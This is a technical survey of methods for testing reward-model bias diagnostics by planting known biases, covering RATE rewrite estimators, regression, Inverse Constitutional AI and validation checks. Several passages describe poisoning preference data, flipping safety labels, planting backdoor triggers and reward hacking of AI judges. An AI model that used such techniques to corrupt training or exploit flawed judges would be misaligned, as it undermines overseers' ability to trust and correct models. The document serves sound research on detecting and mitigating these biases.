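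To test the two models, Liu and colleagues sampled N = 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a language model, marked each answer by adding the phrase with probability q = 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and let the reward model pick the best. A reward model that ignores the phrase should pick a marked answer with a probability of about q. One that always prefers the phrase picks a marked answer whenever there is one, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 10%, a reward model that ignores the phrase should therefore pick a marked answer about 10% of the time, while one that always prefers it does so 57% of the time with 8 answers and 99.9% with 64.

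Selection with the robust model was less sensitive to the phrase than selection with the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the remedy weakened the planted preference. The test did not measure that preference in points, because Liu and colleagues used a ranker, which takes both answers together and returns the probability that one is better than the other. Both models had also trained on data with the phrase, so neither was a clean control.

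Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, measured an effect downstream of the reward model: what language models wrote after reinforcement learning. They built 1,727 preference pairs on prompts in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer with probability 80% and the rejected one with probability 20%. If exactly one answer in each pair has the phrase, this equals ρ = 0.6, and the fitted weight for equally good answers would be ln 4, or 1.39. If they instead added the phrase to each answer independently, pairs with the phrase only in the chosen answer would outnumber the reverse by 16 to 1, and the weight would be 2.77. Comparing an estimate with the true effect of a planted bias requires knowing such details.

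Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained reward models with and without a penalty that discourages them from treating answers with and without the phrase differently. For each test prompt, they sampled 50 answers from the resulting language model. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the penalty, and 19.78% with a version that applied the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. The separate version may have done better because answers with the phrase were better on average, so penalizing all answers together also makes it harder for the reward model to learn quality.

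These figures do not isolate the reward model's bias, because the language model had already learned to open with the phrase from fine-tuning on chosen answers. The example is also an odd case of sycophancy. The user in the template always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true, and the experiment tests a preference for the phrase more than for flattery.

The same team also planted biases by filtering reviews. For Yelp, they kept positive reviews only if they mentioned food, and then trained models to label reviews as positive or negative. With the ordinary reward model, the language model's bias towards "positive" was 7.31 for reviews that mentioned food, 18.88 for price and −15.54 for service, where zero means no bias. A tester who used the filter as the ground truth would have expected food to have the largest effect. Apparently, either the filtering had changed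 more than the intended correlation, or the training had picked up other correlations already in the data.

A bias can also go unnoticed because the language model never tries the behaviour that earns the reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) engineered an AI judge to accept every mathematics answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One language model began to exploit this flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such samples. Another, which started without prior exposure to the loopholes, faced the same flaw but produced only 5 loophole answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit it. Tests for a planted bias should therefore examine the reward model's scores directly.

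### A direct test with the word "AI"

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Tampering*. They had trained reward models on preference data in which the better answers tended to mention "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts outside the training data, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one neutral answer and one that was meant to be the same except that it used "AI" often. The team compared the scores that the two answers received from five reward models trained on the biased data and four outside reward models.

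| Model | Training data | Mean score with "AI" | Mean score without | Standard deviation | "AI" version wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | biased | 5.84 | 5.23 | 1.68 | 76.9% |
| DPO | biased | −2.16 | −2.68 | 1.21 | 74.4% |
| InfoRM | biased | 4.00 | 3.40 | 1.20 | 87.0% |
| WARM | biased | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.97 | 96.8% |
| RRM | biased | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 62.6% |
| Skywork | outside | 3.18 | 7.70 | 9.39 | 24.2% |
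| SARM | outside | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 13.8% |
| URM | outside | 8.96 | 10.53 | 2.43 | 12.9% |
| QRM | outside | 2.75 | 3.11 | 0.68 | 30.3% |

DPO trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but the language model's probabilities imply a score for each answer. InfoRM, WARM and Liu and colleagues' RRM are methods for making reward models more robust. All five models trained on the biased data preferred the "AI" version, and all four outside models preferred the other one. RRM had the weakest preference of the five, which fits Liu and colleagues' result, but it was still biased.

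The word raised scores by almost the same average amount in the ordinary reward model and WARM, 0.61 and 0.64 points. Yet the "AI" version scored higher in 76.9% of comparisons with the ordinary model and 96.8% with WARM, probably because WARM's scores vary less. The bonus was 0.36 standard deviations in the ordinary model and 0.66 in WARM. A report of a planted bias therefore needs both the average change and the share of answers whose score rises.

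A language model wrote both versions, so the "AI" version is not simply the other one with the word inserted. Working "AI" repeatedly into an answer about something else probably makes the answer worse, which would explain why the outside models usually chose the version without it. If so, 50% is the wrong baseline. A model without the planted preference might choose the "AI" version only 13% to 30% of the time, which would make even RRM's 62.6% a large shift. But the outside models differ from the five in their training data and in other ways, so their results only suggest what the baseline would be.

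### Checks to run before any diagnostic

To avoid the rewriting problem, the experimenter can choose a marker that is a fixed string and insert it exactly. For a reward model with scores, the test has these steps:

1. Score held-out answers that lack the marker.
2. Add the marker, character for character as in training, and score the answers again. The average rise is the insertion effect.
3. Take held-out answers that have the marker, remove exactly those characters, and record the average fall in score. This is the deletion effect.
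4. Repeat the insertion with an unrelated phrase of similar length, to make sure that the model is not simply rewarding any opening phrase.

This corresponds to the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for image classifiers. If the insertion and deletion effects differ, the experimenter must specify which one a diagnostic should recover. If both are close to zero, the planting failed. For a ranker like the one Liu and colleagues used, the experimenter can present the marked and unmarked versions together, in both orders, and convert the resulting probability into log-odds.

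Some markers do not allow an exact test because they are hard to change without changing something else in the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out how hard it is to turn an answer of length 100 into an otherwise identical answer of length 50. The same problem affects the length and sycophancy biases that Min and colleagues planted. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) avoids it in synthetic experiments that use numbers instead of text. Each answer consists of ten numbers that carry information about its quality and ten that are irrelevant. Replacing the irrelevant numbers with those of another answer produces a counterfactual pair that differs in nothing else. Because the answers are not text, these experiments cannot test a diagnostic that reads or rewrites answers.

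The doctored model should also be about as accurate as before on ordinary pairs without the marker. Otherwise a diagnostic may detect general damage instead of the planted bias. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show why one overall accuracy figure is not enough. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, used a sparse autoencoder to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, flipped the labels of a small subset and trained new reward models. Before the attack, their smaller model was 92.30% accurate on safety comparisons and 89.39% accurate on chat. The flipped labels substantially reduced accuracy on safety and barely affected chat. An average over both would have made this targeted change look like a modest general decline.

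*Selective Tie Learning* also suggests a way to make the accuracy check more informative. In the three versions of its synthetic data, the irrelevant numbers are positively correlated with quality, negatively correlated with it or unrelated to it. With text, the experimenter can put the marker on the better answers, on the worse answers or on neither. A marker worth 1.10 points on the worse answer reverses the ranking if that answer trails by less than 1.10 points. Accuracy should therefore fall when the marker is on the worse answers, and how far it falls depends on how close the scores in each pair are.

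A clean control should start from the same base model and train on the same prompts for the same number of steps. If the experimenter planted the bias by inserting a new phrase, the best control trains on data where that phrase appears equally often in chosen and rejected answers. This gives the control the same exposure to the phrase without training it to reward the phrase. If the experimenter planted the bias by relabelling, the control can train on the original labels.

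Finally, the experimenter needs to repeat training with several seeds, which set the random starting point or data order. This matters most for markers that never lose, because their weight depends on the details of training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues averaged three runs of reinforcement learning, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses three seeds for each combination of judge and problem set. The experimenter should measure the insertion effect separately for each reward model, because a diagnostic whose estimates vary between seeds may be noisy or may be tracking real differences in the planted bias.

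### The experiment that is still missing

The table lists where researchers have planted biases and for what purpose. One entry comes from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog and describes how researchers planted biases in a language model for auditors to practise on. They sampled answers, counted how many of 51 supposed reward-model biases each answer followed, and trained the model to prefer answers with high counts. They held out 5 of the 51 biases to test whether the behaviour would spread to them.

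| Study | Where the bias was planted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | phrase in 10% of chosen answers | mitigation |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | phrase mostly in chosen answers; filtered reviews | mitigation |
| Shuieh and colleagues | patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data; language models only | mitigation, by comparing training methods |
| *Selective Tie Learning* | irrelevant numbers in synthetic answers | mitigation |
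| He and colleagues | suspected biases in rejected answers | mitigation |
| Shi and colleagues | flipped labels on safety pairs | attack |
| Hahm and colleagues | keyword in the better answers | attack |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | trigger in the prompt | diagnosis and mitigation |
| Min and colleagues | flipped labels favouring length or sycophancy | diagnosis of training data |
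| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | score offset on an AI judge | diagnosis of reward hacking |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | acceptance rule of an AI judge | diagnosis, as a positive control |
| Wang and colleagues | injected biases in a reward model | diagnosis by a discovery method |
| Anthropic | 51 biases in a language model | diagnosis, as practice for auditors |

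Two literature searches on this topic, the later in December 2026, found no single study that trains reward models on corrupted preference labels and then scores counterfactual, regression and discovery methods on them.

Min and colleagues come closest. They trained reward models on their flipped labels and used influence functions to look for the flipped pairs. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, against about 0.6 for the other ranking methods. On the original data, without planted flips, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

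This method finds bad training pairs, which is a different task from identifying the features that a reward model rewards. Like the explanation methods for image classifiers, it required researchers to specify which bias to look for. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues supplied 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and short. As few as 50 examples were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when the examples came from a different dataset.

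*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has a similar limit, because it trained a classifier on labelled examples that already contained the trigger. The classifier's task was to recognise prompts whose trigger had reversed the reward model's preference. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, it was 92.7% accurate with features from a sparse autoencoder and 54.3% accurate with the raw activations.

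*ToxScreen* (2026) is a full test of this kind outside reward models. It provides about 800 language models with planted triggers, covering four attack objectives, several kinds of trigger, several poisoning rates and six sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It scores every method on whether it recovers the planted trigger. One method, which ranks candidate strings by how often they set off the attack, succeeded wherever the trigger worked. Three methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered it. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, so they would have passed a benchmark that counted any misbehaviour as success. A test on reward models also needs to score whether a diagnostic finds the planted bias, since a diagnostic can easily report a real natural bias and miss the planted one.

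A small version of the missing experiment would not take much computing. Testing one marker at three values of ρ, with three seeds per value and three clean controls, would require 12 reward models. Min and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models on a single workstation graphics card.

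## Counterfactual estimates tested against known effects, 2024 and 2025

An experimenter can add a fixed phrase to an answer without changing the rest, but changing its tone, length or helpfulness usually requires a language model, whose rewrites have side effects. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) rewrites each answer twice to cancel out these side effects. Reber and colleagues posted the method in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They tested it in settings where they thought they knew the true effect.

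### What RATE estimates

Let W be 1 if an answer has the feature under test and 0 if it does not. For each answer, imagine two versions, Y(1) and Y(0), that are identical except for the feature. The average treatment effect is the average difference between their scores:

ATE = E[r(Y(1)) − r(Y(0))].

The effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average taken over only the answers that have the feature, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average over only those that lack it. If p is the share of answers with the feature, then ATE = p · ATT + (1 − p) · ATU.

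An evaluation set contains only one of the two versions of each answer. The naive estimator ignores this problem and compares different answers:

naive estimate = average r(y) where W = 1, minus average r(y) where W = 0.

The other two estimators use a language model to write the missing version. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it.

| Estimator | If the answer has the feature | If the answer lacks the feature |
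|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | r(y) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The averages of the two columns estimate the ATT and the ATU, and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives the ATE. RATE never uses the score of the original answer. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

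### One review with typos

The feature in this example is whether a film review starts with a vowel. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o had to make it start with a consonant and then reverse the change.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

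GPT-4o corrected the spelling without being asked. The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither version has typos.

This can work even if the second rewrite does not restore the original. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, then changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the invented breakup, so its effect largely cancels out.

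A single rewrite can still estimate the ATE accurately. Let p be the share of answers with the feature, g₁ the average number of points that the clean-up adds to those answers, and g₀ the average it adds to the rest. If these gains simply add to the score, the single-rewrite estimate is off by (1 − p) · g₀ − p · g₁. When half the answers have the feature and typos are equally common in both halves, the two errors cancel. If only the half with the feature has typos, and correcting them adds 2 points on average, the estimate is 1 point too low.

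### The two assumptions behind RATE

Reber and colleagues distinguish the feature W from two other kinds of property: those that a rewrite never changes, such as the topic, and those that it may change, such as spelling. They assume that the changeable properties of a rewritten answer follow the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes, and that the score is the sum of one part that depends on these properties and another that depends on everything else. The first part then has the same average in both rewrites and cancels out of the difference. Under these assumptions, they prove that RATE is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all.

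Suppose that a friendly tone adds 0.50 points to the reward. Every rewrite also corrects typos, which adds 2.00 points to both the friendly and neutral versions and so cancels out. But the rewriter also adds an offer of further help when it makes an answer friendlier, and leaves the offer out when it makes an answer neutral. If the offer raises the reward by 0.40 points, RATE returns (0.50 + 2.00 + 0.40) − 2.00 = 0.90. If the offer instead lowers the reward by 0.70 points, RATE returns −0.20, which has the wrong sign. One could argue that offering help is part of being friendly. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the feature, so an error under one definition may be a correct estimate under another.

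The assumption about direction also fails if side effects build up. Suppose the second rewrite polishes the text further, adding another 0.20 points. The twice-rewritten version has the feature exactly when the original did, so the ATT comes out 0.20 too high and the ATU 0.20 too low. The ATE is still correct in a balanced evaluation set, but it is 0.12 too high if 80% of the answers have the feature.

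Rewriters seem to add a behaviour more cleanly than they remove it. In a test by He and colleagues, two language-model judges rated, from 1 to 10, how cleanly GPT-5-mini had added or removed a behaviour in 50 pairs of answers. With plain instructions, one judge scored adding 9.38 and removing 7.97, and the other scored them 9.44 and 8.43. Pointing GPT-5-mini to the passages that showed the behaviour raised the removal scores to 9.32 and 9.19.

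These ratings do not measure whether the unwanted edits change a reward model's score, but one of the team's examples suggests that they can. The rewriter added an invitation to specify the type of wave by replacing an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar invitation from a better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. Some of the larger change may have come from losing the irrelevant question.

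The additivity assumption fails when a feature's effect on the reward depends on another property of the answer and the rewriter changes that property. For example, a reward model might add 1.00 point for a friendly tone in a cleanly written answer but only 0.20 in one with typos. If half the original answers have typos, the true average effect is 0.60. If the rewriter removes all the typos, RATE estimates the effect as 1.00.

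Biases planted by random relabelling can be larger in weak answers. If the rewriter also improves those answers, RATE will underestimate the planted bias on the original answers.

### Three tests with planted correlations

For the first test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to the IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a published reward model, and estimated the effect of starting with a vowel on the score, which they expected to be about zero. As they added typos to a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

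The second test treated DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, as a reward model, since it also takes a text and returns a number. A review's length should have little effect on that number. The researchers created 11 datasets by sampling long and short, positive and negative reviews in different proportions. They report a constant sample size of 9,374, but the group sizes they list after dropping texts too long for the classifier add up to 9,148. Across the datasets, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. In the last dataset, comparing averages therefore could not separate the effect of length from that of sentiment.

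The naive estimate of the effect of length changed strongly with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's stayed level. The second rewrite therefore helped much less here than in the test with typos.

In a third test, the researchers estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, using 5,148 answers from the HelpSteer dataset. They made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. They expected a positive effect but did not know its size.

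| Feature | Correlated with | Expected effect | Naive | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | typos | about zero | increasingly negative | increasingly negative | near zero |
| Length | positive sentiment | about zero | changes strongly | near zero, drifting negative | near zero, steady |
| Helpfulness | complexity | positive, size unknown | rises | nearly constant | more stable than single |

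### Planting in the data and planting in the model

In all three tests, the researchers planted a correlation in the evaluation data and did not change the scoring model. This shows whether a diagnostic wrongly reports a pattern in the test answers as a preference of the model. Testing whether it detects an actual preference requires planting the bias in the model.

The tests are good evidence that RATE avoids one kind of false positive, but they provide little evidence about whether it recovers a real effect of known size. A method that always returned zero would pass the first two tests perfectly, and one that always returned the same positive number would pass the third.

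The expected zeros were also assumptions. Starting a review with a vowel seems unlikely to change a reward model's score. Assuming zero is less safe for DistilBERT, because the classifier could have learned a small effect of length from its training data, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge. The steadiness of RATE's estimate is better evidence than its closeness to zero, because the study kept equal numbers of long and short reviews, and of positive and negative ones, throughout. The true ATE should therefore have stayed the same, whatever its value.

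The gap affects their most striking result, that the length bias of published reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. If RATE shrank every effect towards zero, it would pass the first two tests and still make length bias seem to disappear.

The estimated effect of length could shrink, because it depends on how much longer the rewriter makes an answer. If each extra word adds 0.005 points, and long and short answers in the original data differ by 200 words, the effect between those groups is 1 point. But if the two rewrites differ by only 50 words, RATE returns 0.25, which is correct for 50 words but looks like a much weaker bias.

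Double rewriting can also exaggerate an effect. One answer, which the researchers had labelled as negative in sentiment, called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite called it "wonderful", and the rewrite of that called it "disappointing". ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The estimated effect of sentiment is 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with a double rewrite, because the second rewrite is far more negative than the original answer. Reber and colleagues note that sentiment is poorly defined for some answers in this dataset.

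Their comparison of two published reward models may have the same problem. NCSOFT designed one of them to correct several supposed biases of the other, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and NCSOFT's model may have started to penalise complexity. If RATE understates length effects, it probably understates the improvement as well.

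### Scoring rewrites against exact edits

A reward model with a planted marker would supply the missing known effect. Inserting the marker into answers that lack it, with no other change to the text, gives the exact ATU. Deleting it from answers that contain it gives the exact ATT, and the weighted average of the two is the exact ATE. The experimenter then runs the naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimators on the same answers and subtracts the exact effect from each estimate.

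It would be best to plant the marker at several strengths, including zero and some negative values, and plot the estimates against the exact effects. A perfect estimator gives a line through the origin with a slope of 1. Side effects that add a constant amount move the line up or down, while shrinkage lowers the slope. The tests with vowels and review length each examined only the point at zero. Including negative strengths also shows how often an estimator gets the sign wrong, which matters to a developer deciding whether to reward or penalise a feature.

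The experimenter should also check interval coverage, which is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the exact effect. Suppose an estimator is 0.10 points too high on average and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.15 and the interval contains the exact effect about 90% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.015 but the bias stays at 0.10, so the interval almost never contains the exact effect.

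Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, derive a similar limit for panels of AI judges. They use paired rewrites to estimate which irrelevant features sway the judges. Their bound on the error has one term for the limited number of pairs and another for systematic error, and only the first shrinks as pairs are added. Their corrected panels beat the best existing method on 11 of 12 datasets, so imperfect rewrites can be useful. But the datasets test the accuracy of the panels' verdicts, not the accuracy of the estimated feature effects.

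Measuring coverage takes many repetitions, but they would be cheap. An experimenter could split 5,000 answers into 50 sets of 100 and get 50 intervals per reward model. Both rewrites would cost about $12 at the price Reber and colleagues paid, if the answers were as long as their film reviews. The rewrites do not depend on the reward model, so the same ones can be used for every strength, seed and clean control.

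How the experimenter plants the bias determines what the comparison tests. If α is added to the score of every response with the marker, the estimate rises by exactly α · (f₁ − f₀), where f₁ is the share of versions meant to have the marker that do, and f₀ is the share of versions meant to lack it that still have it. If the rewriter inserts the marker 95% of the time and fails to remove it 3% of the time, the estimate rises by 0.92α. A text search can measure both shares without a reward model, so an offset tests only whether the rewriter follows instructions. A bias learned from corrupted labels is a harder test because the bonus for the marker may vary between responses.

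The marker must not be too easy for the rewriter to add, either. If the instruction quotes the planted phrase, the rewriter can copy it, and its success doesn't show how well it changes tone. It is better to use a marker that a script can insert but that the instruction describes only in general terms. For example, the experimenter could plant a preference for any of 20 friendly openings and ask the rewriter for "a friendly opening". The rewriter may then choose an opening that is not on the list, just as it may misjudge what a real reward model scores as friendly.

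A test can also combine the two kinds of planting. For example, adding typos only to the answers with the marker tests whether RATE recovers the planted effect despite the correlated typos.

### Later work on rewrite quality

The closest later test, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), used text classifiers instead of reward models. Its texts came from artificial worlds in which the process that produced each text was known. In one, gender and other attributes influence a job applicant's education and experience, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from those values, a persona and a template. To make a reference counterfactual, *LIBERTy* changed one attribute, updated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write a new statement from the same persona and template.

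Toker and colleagues compared the resulting changes in five models' predictions with the changes estimated by other methods. When a language model edited the finished text, the average error was 0.55, where zero is perfect. The best method, which matched each text to a similar existing one with the changed attribute, had an average error of 0.34. The language-model edits ranked the effects of two changes correctly 49% of the time, roughly what guessing would give, compared with 74% for the best method. On an earlier benchmark with counterfactuals written by people, language-model edits did better than matching. They suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit text, which differs from reproducing how the text came about.

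These results do not carry over directly to RATE. The reference effect of gender includes its effect through education, while a tester of a reward model usually wants to change one feature and keep everything else fixed. GPT-4o may word unrelated sentences differently when it writes the statement again, so the reference is not an exact edit. The benchmark also did not include double rewriting.

Another approach is to compare each edit with a harmless one. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that a language model changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They therefore recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they did this for an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

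They checked that their procedure could detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for another. This control resembles a very strong planted bias, and it tests whether the procedure detects an effect more than how accurately it estimates the effect's size.

For a reward model, the average change in score is less vulnerable to random rewording than a count of changed answers, because random rises and falls cancel out. Consistent side effects don't cancel out, but a paraphrase control can reveal them. If rewording an answer without touching the feature raises its score on average, that rise estimates the clean-up gain that can bias a single rewrite. Reber and colleagues ran a related check on a set of dialogues scored by ArmoRM. If rewriting changed only sentiment, changing it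 and then changing it back should have restored the original distribution of scores, but it didn't.

Wang and colleagues checked the rewrites behind their discovery pipeline in four ways. They first asked GPT-5-mini whether each rewritten answer had the intended feature. For 16 of the 17 candidate biases, at least 91.8% of the rewritten answers had it. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets, which appeared in 29.7% of the original answers and 77.3% of the rewritten ones. Because rewriting raised the feature's frequency by only 47.6 percentage points, a true effect of 1 point would appear as about 0.48.

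The team also compared three rewriters from different companies and found that their rewrites of the same answer had positively correlated effects on its score. This makes it less likely that a bias comes from one rewriter's unintended changes, but all three could make the same unintended change, such as correcting typos. GPT-5-mini, one of the three rewriters, gave most of the rewrites 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. When a language model read an original and its rewrite, it could usually name the feature, which shows that the intended change was noticeable but not that it was the only change.

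To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature. Each estimate therefore compares the original with a single rewrite that adds the feature, so nothing offsets the clean-up gain g₀. They told the rewriters not to correct mistakes in the original, which should reduce this error, but none of the four checks measures by how much.

Nobody appears to have checked rewrite-based estimates for a reward model against exact edits, although three of these 17 candidates would make this easy. A short script can put three spaces between words, add "Hope this helps!" to the end of an answer or put a fixed disclaimer at the start. Scoring the same answers before and after the edit would give its exact effect on Skywork-V2-8B, with no need to plant a bias. Planting one would let the experimenter choose the size of the effect and test whether the estimates grow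 in proportion to it.

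## Regression and preference-description methods tested on known preferences, 2024 to 2026

Regression diagnostics use answers as they stand. This avoids a rewriter's side effects, but correlations among the features can mislead the regression.

### Scoring a regression on a planted bias

The experimenter scores a regression by comparing the planted marker's coefficient with the effect of inserting that marker. Running the same regression on clean controls shows how often the method flags a marker that has no effect.

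Suppose that a doctored reward model adds 1.0 point for the marker and 0.5 points for every 100 words, and that the marked answers in the evaluation set are 60 words longer on average. A regression with the marker as its only feature credits the marker with the extra length:

coefficient = 1.0 + 0.5 × (60/100) = 1.3.

In a clean control, where the marker has no effect, the same regression gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. This is omitted-variable bias, and here it produces a false positive. Collecting more data makes the false effect more statistically significant. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 within both the marked and unmarked groups, the standard error is 0.30 with 100 answers, half of them marked, and the effect usually won't be significant. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.095 and the false effect is highly significant.

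The table shows what happens with other feature lists, assuming that half the answers have the marker and that lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words within each half.

| Features in the regression | Doctored: marker | Doctored: 100 words | Control: marker | Control: 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 1.30 | – | 0.30 | – |
| Marker and length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Length only | – | 0.64 | – | 0.50 |

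Adding length to the regression corrects both estimates, because it then compares marked and unmarked answers of equal length. This works only if such answers exist. If lengths varied by just 10 words within each half, the marker and length would be almost interchangeable, and the standard error of the marker's coefficient would roughly triple.

The correction also depends on how accurately the experimenter measures the added feature. A script can count words exactly, but a feature such as complexity needs a rating from a person or a language model. If half of the variation in those ratings among equally marked answers is error, the regression removes only half of the bias, and the control still shows 0.15.

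Sometimes the marker itself adds the extra words. For example, inserting a 60-word disclaimer raises the score by 1.3, so the regression without length gives the right answer. The coefficient of 1.0 from the regression with length is the disclaimer's effect when 60 other words are removed to keep the answer the same length.

If the marker is missing from the feature list, the regression cannot detect it and attributes part of its effect to any listed features that correlate with it. In the example, the length coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.64, so a tester would see a stronger length bias and no sign of the marker. If only 1% of answers had the marker, the length coefficient would be 0.506, which is almost unchanged.

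An empty result is just as hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate features on the part of RewardBench 2 that covers precise instruction-following, and none was significant. They could not tell whether the data contained no simple pattern or one that their features could not express. Real preference data also make it hard to know what to control for, because biases in training data often occur together with other factors, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out.

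Regressions on preference labels, unlike regressions on scores, can also underestimate a marker's effect when they omit other qualities, even if those qualities are unrelated to the marker. Suppose the marker is worth 1 point, and other qualities favour the marked answer by 2 points in half the pairs and the unmarked answer by 2 points in the rest. The marked answer then wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A logistic regression with only the marker gives a coefficient of 0.45, less than half the true value. A tester who has access to the reward model should therefore use differences in score as the outcome.

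### Written principles recovered from synthetic preferences

Someone has to supply the feature list for an ordinary regression. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model write it. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a list of written principles, the constitution. Their method runs this in reverse, starting from the judgements and looking for principles that would reproduce them:

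1. A language model reads one preference pair at a time and proposes rules that might explain the choice.
2. The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, choosing an answer or marking the rule as irrelevant.
4. The method ranks the rules by correct minus incorrect choices and keeps the top five.

To check the result, the researchers have a language model relabel the pairs using only the five rules, then count how many of the original labels it reproduces.

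Tests of the method used three synthetic datasets, each with three known rules and ten pairs per rule. Every step used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the figures are averages over six runs.

| Dataset | Known rules | Labels reproduced without rules | With the five rules | With rules picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 37.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
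| Aligned | truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% | 69.4% |
| Unaligned | the aligned labels, reversed | 0% | 84.4% | 31.1% |

The last column comes from runs that skipped steps 3 and 4, and its results show that testing the candidates matters a great deal. The aligned dataset is a weak test of recovery compared with the other two, because GPT-3.5-Turbo already preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers and could have proposed those rules without learning anything from the labels.

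These percentages measure how many labels the rules reproduce, not the recovery rate. Findeis and colleagues printed the best, median and worst lists for each dataset. The worst list for the unaligned data has five rules about unenthusiastic, vague or generic answers and none about false ones. It therefore missed one of the three planted preferences completely but still reproduced 73% of the labels.

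On the orthogonal dataset, none of the three printed lists mentions green, and the best one has two rules favouring blue, the opposite of the stated preference. The labels probably did favour blue, because that list reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would be hard to explain if ten of them favoured green. The published prompts for generating the data also suggest this, since they list the preferred option first for pets and ice cream, and blue first for T-shirts. If so, the method found the real preference, and a grader who trusted the written rule would have counted a miss. Experimenters who plant a bias in labels should count how many labels favour each option before they grade a method.

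The test's main limit is that the researchers generated and scored the rules on the same 30 pairs, as they acknowledge. A rule can therefore score well by describing particular examples. One of the best rules for the unaligned data favours answers with "incorrect details about the US capital". This rule fits the data because all ten pairs on truthfulness asked for the capital of the United States, but it would be useless on new questions. For comparison, a small reward model they fine-tuned on the same pairs reproduced 100% of the labels in all three datasets, though they warn that this probably overstates its ability.

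The preferences were also easy to detect. The answers were a few sentences long at most, the two in a pair differed mainly in the planted feature, and the rule determined every label. If a marker were planted by relabelling a fraction of ordinary pairs, those pairs would also differ in quality in many ways, and a method would sometimes pick up those differences instead of the marker.

On human data, the team did separate the two steps, extracting rules from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. After they reversed all the labels, GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed labels with the extracted rules and 27% without. This shows that the rules carry over to new pairs, but it does not test whether the method recovers a particular preference, since nobody knows which preferences the original annotators had.

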